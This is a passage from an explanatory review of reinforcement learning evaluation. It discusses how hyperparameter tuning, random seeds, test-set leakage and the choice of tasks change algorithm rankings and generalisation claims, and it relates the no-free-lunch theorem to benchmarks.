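The spread was at most 5% in the paper's supervised learning experiments. TD-MPC comes closest to that, but on 17 of the 48 tasks even its 95th percentile run scored below 200 points. Measuring percentiles takes many runs, since the 5th percentile of five runs is little more than the worst one, so the method is impractical for large language models.

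### A measure of dependence on tuning

Variation between runs is a matter of luck, and more runs average it out. Dependence on tuning remains however many runs a researcher does. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure it: compare an algorithm tuned separately for each environment with the same algorithm using one setting everywhere. (A "setting" here means a full set of hyperparameter values.)

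The first step is to put the environments on a common scale. For each algorithm, environment and setting, they calculate the average return over the whole of training, so that fast learning counts as well as the final result. They then pool all the results in an environment and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p₅ and p₉₅. The normalised score of algorithm ω in environment e with setting h is

Γ(ω, e, h) = (performance − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

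A score of 0 means performance at the 5th percentile of everything tried in that environment, and 1 means the 95th. Unlike Procgen's fixed constants, these reference points depend on which algorithms and settings a study includes, so scores from separate studies are not comparable.

The algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity, Φ, is then

Φ(ω) = (1/|E|) Σ max_h Γ(ω, e, h) − max_h (1/|E|) Σ Γ(ω, e, h)

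Both sums run over the environments in the set E. The first term averages the scores obtained with each environment's own best setting. The second is the highest average score obtained when the same setting is used in every environment.

Take an algorithm with three possible learning rates and two environments:

| Learning rate | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
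| Low | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With separate tuning, the algorithm uses the high rate in the first environment and the low rate in the second, for a mean of (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The best single rate for both environments is the medium one, with a mean of 0.70. So Φ = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and about a quarter of the tuned score depends on tuning for each environment.

Φ can't be negative, because you can always choose the same setting everywhere when tuning each environment separately. It is zero if one setting is best in every environment, but also if an algorithm fails equally with every setting, just as a random policy has almost no generalisation gap. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot Φ against the tuned score instead of ranking algorithms by Φ alone.

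Rearranging the definition shows what happens to someone who cannot tune:

score with one fixed setting = tuned score − Φ

If a modification raises the tuned score by 0.05 and Φ by 0.08, the fixed-setting score falls by 0.03. On a benchmark that reports only tuned scores, the modification would look like an improvement.

An algorithm can have a low Φ even if most of its settings fail. Φ could be zero with one excellent setting and 624 useless ones, and a newcomer would still have to find the excellent one. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) judge variants of SAC on their results across an entire random search, with about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. They tested whether SAC would become more robust if it learned how much better each action is than the policy's average, instead of each action's full value, and found that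 it did not. They drew the settings from a region centred on values tuned for ordinary SAC, which may have put the other variants at some disadvantage.

### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same Φ even though one needs a single hyperparameter adjusted for each environment and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore define a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned for each environment, with the rest fixed at their values in the best single setting, for the algorithm to reach 95% of its fully tuned score. The 95% threshold is a convention, and users can change it to suit their needs.

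In the example above, 95% of the tuned score is 0.9025. Suppose the algorithm also has a small or large entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out action probabilities, as in PPO. If all three rows of the table use the small bonus, changing the learning rate alone gives 0.95, and the effective dimensionality is 1. Now suppose that the low rate gets its scores only with the large bonus, and that every combination not in the table scores 0. Changing the learning rate alone then gives 1.0 in the first environment but leaves the second at 0.7. The mean is 0.85, which is below 0.9025, so both hyperparameters need tuning and the effective dimensionality is 2.

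The most important hyperparameters can also vary by environment, as *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found across 57 continuous-control environments.

### Seven versions of PPO

Adkins and colleagues tried their measures on ordinary PPO and six versions that normalise some quantity inside the algorithm. The size of rewards and observations varies widely between environments, and rescaling them is supposed to make one setting suit more environments. The researchers varied four hyperparameters, with five values each, which makes 625 settings:

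- the learning rate of the network that chooses actions;
- the learning rate of the network that predicts returns;
- the weight of the entropy bonus;
- λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on rewards it has actually received, as opposed to its own predictions.

They trained every version with every hyperparameter setting 200 times on each of five simulated bodies, which took over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of computing time on a single GPU. They left out any setting that made a version's training break down in more than 10% of runs.

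The paper lists settings for each body that appear to be the best ones found. Those for ordinary PPO are all different:

| Body | λ | Entropy weight | Learning rate, actions | Learning rate, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

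The entropy weight for Walker2d is 100 times the weight for Hopper, although both bodies are learning to move forward in the same simulator.

None of the six modifications both raised the tuned score and lowered Φ. (An "advantage" is an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average.)

| What the version rescales | Tuned score | Sensitivity Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages, using the mean and standard deviation of each batch | Higher | Higher, but by less |
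| Advantages, using the range of recent returns (two versions) | Higher | Higher by more |
| The returns that the network learns to predict | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher |
| Observations (two versions) | Almost unchanged | Perhaps slightly lower |

For the two versions that use the range of recent returns, Φ rose by more than the tuned score did, so by these estimates they would do worse than ordinary PPO if all five bodies had to share one setting. One of them also needed more hyperparameters tuned to reach 95% of its best score. Adkins and colleagues conclude that some published improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning.

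The researchers caution that Φ describes an algorithm on a particular set of environments, and theirs contains five similar ones. When they left out each environment in turn, the versions of PPO they tested mostly kept their positions relative to ordinary PPO. Rescaling the predicted returns might have looked better on tasks whose rewards differ more in size. Φ also depends on how finely the search divides each hyperparameter's range and on the method of normalisation.

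Adding easy environments can make an algorithm look less sensitive. If the earlier example had a third environment in which every setting scores 1.0, Φ would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Percentile normalisation partly prevents this effect, because it stretches small differences between settings until they fill the scale.

Adkins and colleagues, like Henderson and colleagues, measured performance in the training environment. The definition of Φ doesn't require this, so a researcher could calculate it from test return to measure how much zero-shot performance depends on tuning for each game. They would then need a way to tune without using the test levels.

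### Tuning for a family of environments

In *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational*, Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer (2022) tuned agents for whole families of environments, such as a pendulum under different strengths of gravity. Each task had two versions, one in which the agent could see the context (for the pendulum, the strength of gravity) and one in which it could not. An automatic tuner trained eight agents at once and adjusted their hyperparameters during training.

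Giving agents the context raised the best scores from −312 to −262 for the pendulum and from −185 to −80 for Acrobot, a two-link arm whose first link varied in length. But it also made good settings harder to find. Most Acrobot runs that included the context failed, even with tuned settings. In a lunar landing task, tuning improved only the agents without the context.

A researcher who gives both kinds of agent the same settings may therefore be measuring how well the settings suit each kind rather than the value of seeing the context. Eimer and colleagues call their results preliminary because they ran the tuner with only one random seed per case. They also report only training performance. *Contextualize Me* (2022) also reports that tuning differs depending on whether the agent can see the context, but it uses the same three tasks, so it adds little independent support.

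*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) used 160 generated control problems whose best possible results were known in advance. It trained PPO on half of them with one optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and on the other half with another. The optimiser changed how much the agents' shortfall from the best possible result varied between problems, which a single average would not show.

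In *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, Song, Du and Jackson (2019) tested how hyperparameters affect performance in unseen contexts. In an artificial family of environments without randomness, test performance was better with a lower discount factor, γ, which gives later rewards less weight during learning. When they added noise to the transitions between states, a higher γ was better. In CoinRun, making agents act at random some of the time narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked, so a researcher who tunes one hyperparameter and then changes another may have to tune the first again.

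### What tuning does to the gap

The most direct evidence on hyperparameters and the generalisation gap comes from Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*. They trained agents in one physics simulator, either MuJoCo or PyBullet, and tested them in the other. The study covered four tasks and four algorithms, with 100 hyperparameter settings per combination and three runs per setting, for a total of 9,600 trained agents.

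They then fitted a model that predicts the gap from the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and used Shapley values to measure how much each factor contributed to each prediction. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding one factor, over all the orders in which the factors could be added. In PPO, A2C (an older relative of PPO) and DDPG, higher learning rates and lower values of γ went with smaller gaps. In SAC, γ mattered most, and lower values again went with smaller gaps.

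The model picked out a version of A2C as the best configuration and a version of SAC as the worst. Neither had actually been trained, so Kong and colleagues looked up the closest settings that had been. These are the gaps for agents trained in MuJoCo and tested in PyBullet:

| Task | A2C, predicted best | SAC, predicted worst |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −816 | 5,175 |
| Hopper | 46 | 355 |
| InvertedPendulum | −268 | 251 |
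| Walker2D | −21 | 997 |

The choice of algorithm and hyperparameters can change the generalisation gap by thousands of points. This weakens the argument that measuring the gap avoids the problem of brittleness.

It is much less clear that the configurations with small gaps are better. Kong and colleagues chose them by the gap alone and do not give their test returns. The recommended A2C agent has a γ of about 0.82, so a reward ten steps away gets only 13% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with about 90% for the SAC agent. Because the A2C agent discounts later rewards so heavily, it may have a small gap simply because it learned less in its 100,000 training steps. An agent can hardly lose 5,175 points between simulators unless it first earned several thousand, so the "worst" SAC agent could well have the higher return in both.

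The large negative gap for A2C on HalfCheetah is also suspicious. Agents rarely do 816 points better in an unfamiliar simulator, and a likely reason is that the same behaviour earns more reward in PyBullet than in MuJoCo. Running a random policy in both simulators, as Keshari recommends for Procgen, would test this. Normalising each task's returns before fitting the model would also help, because HalfCheetah's large scores now dominate the averages.

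Kong and colleagues' advice to lower γ also conflicts with some of Song and colleagues' results, where either raising or lowering γ worked better depending on how noisy the environment was.

### Tuning language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models has its own hyperparameters, and testing many settings takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did most of the search on a small model from the same family, stopped unpromising runs early, and then trained the large model with the best setting found. They compared this with the recommended settings of VeRL, a widely used training library, using the GRPO algorithm throughout. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

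| Model | Benchmark | Recommended settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | GSM8K | 67.32 | 87.11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | MATH | 22.99 | 48.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.47 | 88.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 63.21 | 68.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | GSM8K | 93.03 | 94.84 |
| Qwen3 14B | MATH | 70.21 | 71.83 |

The same recommended settings were nearly good enough for Qwen3 and very bad for Llama, so comparing the two models after training with these settings would have exaggerated the difference between them. Tuning does not always help. With the same 48-hour budget, an established tuning method gave Qwen2.5 a score of 81.65% on GSM8K, lower than its score with the recommended settings. On MATH, however, the same method reached 70.29% and beat the paper's own method.

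The learning rate had the largest effect. On a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy rose with the learning rate up to one millionth and then declined. The learning rate was also one of the settings that transferred least reliably from small models to large ones, and rates that worked well on the small model could make the large one overfit. Settings ranked similarly on the small and large models (a rank correlation of 0.90), but this figure was calculated from only five settings.

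Tuning made more difference on harder questions. It raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 91.08% to 91.30% on the easiest of MATH's five levels, and from 38.80% to 46.07% on the hardest. A benchmark made up mostly of easy questions would therefore make the training method look less sensitive to its hyperparameters than it is.

These effects are large compared with the differences that researchers use to study generalisation in language models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, the 7B Qwen2.5 model and its oracle differed by 0.04 points on MATH, whereas tuning alone changed the score of a model of the same size and family by about five points. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison across a range of hyperparameters to find out whether the near-zero difference comes from the benchmark or from one well-chosen setting.

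## How tuning and the choice of tasks change which algorithm looks best

Tuning helps some algorithms more than others, so it can change which one looks best. Omi, Bae and colleagues studied this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026) by training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours.

The algorithms learn offline, from recordings of how a person or another program behaved, without trying any actions themselves. Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from simulated control tasks, such as walking, crossing a maze or opening a door with a robot hand. Five of the algorithms ran on both halves and five only on the control tasks. Each trained policy then ran for 100 episodes in the environment its recordings came from. The study therefore compares algorithms across tasks and does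 not measure a gap between training and test contexts.

Omi and colleagues scale returns so that a random policy's return becomes 0 and the average return in the recordings becomes 1. They summarise each algorithm's scores with the interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. The optimality gap is unrelated to the generalisation gap.

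### Rankings before and after tuning

The researchers ran five of the algorithms with their original code and recommended settings, or with the settings published for the most similar dataset. They compared the results with those of their own tuned versions on 49 shared datasets. With the published settings, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps to actions close to those in the recordings, did better than implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. After tuning, IQL did better than BCQ on both summaries, so someone with the resources to tune would have picked the weaker of the two by relying on the results from the published settings. The tuned versions also ran on different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

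The full search tried up to about 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset, more than most researchers can run, so Omi and colleagues checked how small a search would give the same ranking. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of algorithms and −1 when they disagree on every pair. On the control tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking took longer to settle, so a team that stops tuning when scores level off may publish the wrong ranking. On Atari, the ranking had mostly settled after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising.

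Repeating the same few settings with more random seeds does not solve this. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or in 83% after removing outliers. The two kinds of variation were about equal only among the best quarter of settings.

It is also hard to know in advance which hyperparameters to tune. The researchers calculated how strongly each one correlated with the score in each environment, ignoring interactions between hyperparameters.

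| Algorithm | Most influential on control tasks | Most influential on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Discount factor γ | Learning rate |
| CQL, which values actions cautiously | Threshold for its caution penalty | Learning rate |
| Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return | Number of hidden units | Learning rate |
| ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions | Learning rate | Not tested |
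| Diffusion Policy, which builds actions by removing noise in steps | Number of steps | Not tested |

These are the overall leaders, and the order changes between environments. For ACT, the number of actions it carries out before predicting again mattered more than the learning rate on five datasets, including one of the door-opening sets. A researcher who tunes only the learning rate, as many do, would give some algorithms most of the benefit of tuning and others very little.

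Good hyperparameter settings partly carry over to new environments. Omi and colleagues built new defaults by taking the median value of each hyperparameter among the best 10% of runs on other environments. On 25 environments left out of that calculation, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with a standard library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning.

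### Different tasks, different winners

ACT came first on the full set of 57 control datasets. To test whether smaller benchmarks would give the same winner, the researchers drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes. An algorithm other than ACT came first on both summaries in 24.7% of subsets with 10 datasets, 20.8% with 15, 15.5% with 20 and still about 10% with 25.

Published evaluations are often this small. The original evaluation of Decision Transformer used 12 control datasets. The random subsets include a subset of 10 datasets on which Decision Transformer wins by a margin, and a subset of 12 on which BCQ does. The percentages probably understate how often two independent benchmarks would disagree, because each subset is compared with a full set that contains it.

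The table gives interquartile means for each collection of control tasks.

| Collection | Datasets | ACT | BCQ | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 0.878 | 0.499 | ACT |
| Kitchen, a robot arm using appliances | 3 | 2.129 | 0.161 | ACT |
| Adroit, a robot hand | 12 | 0.605 | 0.570 | Decision Transformer (0.747) |
| PointMaze, a moving point in a maze | 8 | 0.183 | 0.283 | BCQ |
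| MuJoCo, mostly simple moving bodies | 28 | 1.035 | 1.017 | IQL |

Several of these leads could be due to chance, because the scores vary greatly within each collection. BCQ's failure on Atari is much clearer. It leads on PointMaze but scored 0.052 on Atari, where the other four algorithms all scored at least 0.84. One of the simplest methods, which imitates only the better recordings, scored highest on Atari. CQL came last on the control tasks but third on Atari.

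Rankings also changed with the source of the recordings. The researchers ranked the algorithms separately on recordings made by people, trained agents, scripted controllers and two kinds of mixture. The average τ between these rankings was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 between rankings on random groups of datasets of the same sizes. They also trained a model to recommend three algorithms based on a dataset's properties. For families of environments absent from its training data, the recommendations included the best algorithm 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the three algorithms with the best overall averages.

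### Settings that suit only a few random seeds

The best score in a large search usually overstates how good the winning setting is, because the score is partly due to luck. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good, with an average return of 50, and that single runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If each setting gets one run, the best of the 20 scores will be about 69 on average, but a rerun of the winning setting will average 50. With five runs per setting, luck partly cancels out and the best average falls to about 58, which is still too high.

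In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured this kind of overfitting. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, the two-link arm, with several automatic methods, then retrained it with the chosen settings on new seeds. A seed here is the number that fixes an agent's starting weights and the random events in its training, not the number that picks a Procgen level. One method, DEHB, tries many settings in short runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. The figures are average penalties, so lower is better.

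| Tuning method | Seeds per setting | Tuning seeds | New seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| Random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Random search | 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 |

DEHB looked slightly better than random search on the tuning seeds but far worse on new ones. The settings it found did more than four times worse on new seeds, and using five seeds per setting instead of one did not help. The problem also appeared on Procgen, where the tuning method PB2 found settings for IDAAC on BigFish that did about five times worse on new seeds.

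Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results on another. It would be unfair to compare a new method's score on its tuning seeds with an older method's score on new seeds. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this rule by numbering its tuning seeds from 100,000 upwards to keep them separate from its evaluation seeds.

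They also recommend giving every method the same tuning budget. IDAAC's original developers used 810 training runs to tune it. On three Procgen games, DEHB needed only 64 runs to find settings that matched or beat theirs on average, so it tuned better here than the Acrobot results suggest.

Researchers do not have to run each setting more than once when searching for hyperparameters. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, used random search with 100 training runs to tune PPO on a pole-balancing task, then tested the chosen setting on 20 different seeds. The chosen setting scored 139.1 when the search ran each setting once, but 105.7 when it ran each five times, because the search could then try only 20 settings. On a second task with the same number of runs, repeating made almost no difference.

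### When test levels stop being unseen

The same thing happens with levels when researchers choose hyperparameters or a checkpoint by test return. The test levels are then no longer unseen, even though the agent never trained on them. The chosen version's score includes some luck on those levels. This luck raises the test return but not the training return, so it also makes the generalisation gap look smaller.

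*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) tuned its method, PLR, on Procgen. In PLR, an agent practises more often on levels where it predicts its own return badly. The researchers tried 180 combinations of settings, with four runs per game, and chose the one with the highest mean test return over the 16 games. Procgen can generate billions of levels, so the chosen settings are unlikely to have won by luck on a few of them, but the search did use information from levels outside the 200 training levels. When the researchers reused these settings on Procgen's hard levels, PLR's test return was still 35% higher than that of PPO with randomly chosen levels, so luck in the search cannot explain the whole improvement.

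Evidence from supervised learning suggests that this kind of leakage can be fairly harmless. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and chose settings on either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on a simplified digit task. The best model on each of the five benchmarks was the same either way, and only models close together in the ranking changed order.

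This held because every model got the same advantage. On the digit task, one network scored 63.58% when tuned on the validation set and 64.75% when tuned on the test set. A better network scored 64.25% when tuned on the validation set, so comparing that score with the first network's 64.75% would rank the weaker network first.

Fregonara and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where the danger is probably greater. Tanaka and Mahmood found much more variation between identical runs in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and the more scores vary by luck, the more a researcher can gain by picking the best one. The experiment covered only random searches, mostly of 30 settings, and did not measure what happens when many teams reuse the same test set for years.

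Researchers could easily avoid the problem on Procgen by training on 150 of the 200 training levels, choosing settings by return on the other 50, retraining on all 200 and only then using the test levels. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends stating exactly which environments are for training and which are for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments.

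### One setting for every environment

Tuning separately for each environment takes a lot of computation and makes rankings unreliable. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms in six small environments, 250 times with each hyperparameter setting, and treated the resulting order as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers, each using a small sample of those runs. With three runs per setting, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on Acrobot and 7% on pole balancing. Even with 30 runs per setting, 22% were wrong on Acrobot.

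Their alternative is to make each algorithm use one setting everywhere:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Replace each score with the share of all runs in that environment that it beats, counting every algorithm and setting.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average over the environments.
4. Run that setting many more times and report the results.

This gives a fixed-setting score, like the one used to calculate Φ. With three runs per setting in the first step, all 10,000 simulated papers found the correct overall order. One neural-network algorithm that had looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment did worse than random in two of the benchmark's six environments when it used a single setting for all of them.

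Many researchers save time by tuning on a few environments and reporting results on more. An early proposal for Atari was to tune on five of the 57 games. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two randomly chosen environments out of six, with three runs per setting, only about 40% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms correctly. One algorithm, DQN, could score almost anywhere between 0.05 and 0.98 on a lunar landing task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings still varied widely with 100 runs per setting, so the small number of runs was not the main problem. Even tuning on four of the six environments was not enough to separate the two best algorithms.

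The benchmark gives stable rankings partly because it tunes on all six environments it reports. Its results show that one setting can work across those six, but not that the setting would work in a seventh. Tuning on two environments and testing on six is closer to using an algorithm on a new task. When researchers did this, their conclusions depended heavily on which two environments they picked.

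### Two versions of the Hopper

Results may not carry over even between two tasks that look the same. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the one-legged Hopper in two popular task collections, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both versions run on the same physics simulator and reward the Hopper for moving forward. The DeepMind version has an extra body part and joint, calculates rewards differently and lets an episode continue after the Hopper falls.

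They trained new agents in each version, with 30 runs per algorithm. SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind one. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned almost no reward on the DeepMind version. Learning a model would therefore seem helpful, or at least harmless, to a researcher using the Gym version, but harmful to one using the DeepMind version.

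Voelcker and colleagues suspected that the difference came from Gym's rule of ending episodes early, so they also tried the Gym version without it. MBPO then did badly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule explains only part of the difference. A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward and tries to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its developers had reported that it learned a variety of moving skills on Gym, but on the DeepMind version the Hopper mostly learned to fall into different poses and stay there.

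The original papers for all four algorithms reported results on the Gym version, so the algorithms' usual settings may suit it better. Methods that learn a model can still do well on the other version, as TD-MPC2 does. The reversal shows that a shared name and goal are weak evidence that algorithms will rank the same way on two tasks, though one pair of environments is too few to tell how common such reversals are.

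### Saying that one method generalises better

The JumpStart, cross-environment and Hopper studies did not test agents on unseen levels, so their exact figures don't apply to generalisation benchmarks. Published Procgen results show a similar dependence on the choice of tasks, however. *Prioritized Level Replay* compares PLR with UCB-DrAC, the method that trains on altered screen images, and gives each method's test return relative to PPO's. Leaving out one game at a time gives these approximate averages:

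| Games included | PLR | UCB-DrAC |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 128% | 130% |
| All except Dodgeball | 130% | 118% |
| All except BigFish | 117% | 123% |

PLR and UCB-DrAC are practically tied on the full benchmark, but removing Dodgeball puts PLR ahead by 12 points, while removing BigFish puts UCB-DrAC ahead by about 6. The ranking of newer methods also depends on the game. Zisselman and colleagues report that PPG beats IDAAC on StarPilot by 47.2 to 37.0, but IDAAC beats PPG on BigFish by 18.5 to 11.2.

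The apparent size of an improvement depends on the baseline as much as on the games. On Plunder, the PLR paper reports a test return of 8.7 for PLR and 5.1 for PPO, an improvement of 71%. Zisselman and colleagues list the same 8.7 for PLR but 7.8 for PPO, which makes the improvement only 12%.

A higher average test return is therefore not enough to show that one method generalises better than another. Both methods should have had the same tuning budget, and researchers should have chosen the settings without using the test seeds or test levels. The methods' ranking should also stay the same when individual games are left out. These requirements still apply if researchers report the generalisation gap instead, since Kong and colleagues found that the gap changes greatly with the algorithm's settings.

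If the order depends on the games, a claim about particular games is more accurate than a claim about which algorithm is better overall. PLR has a higher test return than UCB-DrAC on Leaper (6.8 against 4.4) but a lower one on Dodgeball (1.8 against 5.1). Someone choosing a method for a new task would learn more from finding out what an agent must do in those two games than from the averages of 128% and 130%.

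## Why there may be no single measure of progress

The ranking of algorithms can depend on which games a benchmark contains, and Kirk and colleagues doubt that a bigger benchmark with many more kinds of task would solve this. They think zero-shot generalisation is unlikely to have a single general measure of progress, because the term covers so many different problems.

### A class of problems

The definition of zero-shot policy transfer does not require the training and test contexts to resemble each other. A robot that has learned to stack blocks might be tested on blocks of a new colour, a new arrangement, or more blocks than it stacked in training. A policy for treating patients might be applied to someone who reacts to a drug differently from the patients in training.

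Kirk and colleagues see no assumption that all these problems share. They point out that it is easy to design contexts in which generalisation is impossible without detailed knowledge of the test contexts. Any method that works must therefore rely on a further assumption about how training and test are related, and it may do harm where that assumption is false. For example, learning to ignore colour helps an agent cope with a repainted background, but in Heist the agent needs colour to match keys to locks.

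This is why they think that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others, and that the field's aims may even conflict. In support, they suggest that "some analogy" of the no-free-lunch theorem applies, but they do not prove such a theorem for reinforcement learning.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for a good solution without knowing anything about the problem in advance. A problem is a function f that gives each solution in a finite set X a value from a finite set of possible values. At each step, the algorithm uses everything it has seen so far to pick a solution it has not tried, then learns its value. Its performance can be any function of the values it has found, such as the best one, but cannot depend on computing time.

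Let F be the set of all possible functions from solutions to values. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, slightly simplified, the theorem is that for any two algorithms a and b, any performance measure c, any score k and any number of steps m up to the size of X,

Σ δ(k, c(found(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(found(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over every problem f in F. Here, found(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a finds in m steps on f, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which an algorithm scores exactly k. Since the counts match for every k, the two algorithms have the same average score and the same spread of scores over all possible problems.

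In a small example, there are three solutions, each worth 0 or 1. Algorithm a tries solutions 1 and 2, algorithm b tries solutions 1 and 3, and each algorithm's score is the best value it finds.

| Values of solutions 1, 2 and 3 | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, then anything (four functions) | 1 | 1 |

Each algorithm scores 1 on six of the eight functions. An algorithm that used the value of solution 1 to decide where to look next would also score 1 on six, because over all eight functions that value carries no information about the values of the other two. For the same reason, an algorithm that always climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum, on average over all problems, than one that always descends.

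Two algorithms with equal average scores can still differ in ways that a user might care about. Suppose that on eleven problems algorithm a scores 10, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, while algorithm b scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Their averages are equal because they have the same eleven scores in a different order. But a beats b by 10 points on one problem, while b never beats a by more than one point. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head distinction and note that their theorem does not rule it out.

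### What the theorem implies for benchmarks

A related theorem for supervised learning is more relevant to generalisation because it concerns errors on inputs outside the training set. If every possible target function is equally likely, then under certain conditions on how errors are counted, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on those inputs.

Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the worst does just as well on average over all possible targets.

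Benchmarks rely on the same kind of inference. Wolpert imagines two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have outperformed Professor Jones's on most problems so far, but we cannot conclude that Smith's will continue to do so without some assumption about which problems will come next. Similarly, a high score on 16 Procgen games is evidence about a seventeenth task only if the tasks are related.

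Wolpert does not recommend choosing the worst algorithm, and admits that it is difficult to construct cases where doing so helps. Scientists already assume, usually without stating it, that performance on held-out data predicts later performance. He thinks this assumption justifies contests with hidden test sets, although it is very hard to write down as a probability distribution over problems.

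### A coin with two meanings

A conflict can arise with only two test problems, without averaging over every possible one. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent earns 1 for getting there. The agent cannot tell from its experience whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the right-hand end.

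Two families of test levels can look identical on screen, with the coin at the left-hand end in both. In family 1 the reward moves with the coin, while in family 2 the reward stays at the right-hand end. Family 1 has weight w and family 2 has weight 1 − w.

| Policy | Training return | Family 1 | Family 2 | Weighted test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | w |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
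| Pick an end at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin-seeking policy scores higher than the policy of going right if w is above 0.5, and lower if w is below 0.5. More generally, a policy that cannot tell the families apart and goes to the coin with probability q scores q in family 1 and 1 − q in family 2, so any gain in one family is an equal loss in the other. If the weights are equal, all such policies tie, including the random one.

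Using the generalisation gap instead of test return does not help, because it ranks the two policies that always succeed in training in the same order. Their gaps are 1 − w and w. With equal weights, the random policy has the smallest gap of the three policies, at zero.

Which test is relevant depends on what the coin represents, and someone has to decide that. If it represents a valuable object that the agent should collect, the relevant test is family 1. Family 2 is relevant if the coin represents a yellow sign that happened to hang above a robot's loading dock during training, because the robot should still go to the dock after someone moves the sign.

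### When one policy can be best everywhere

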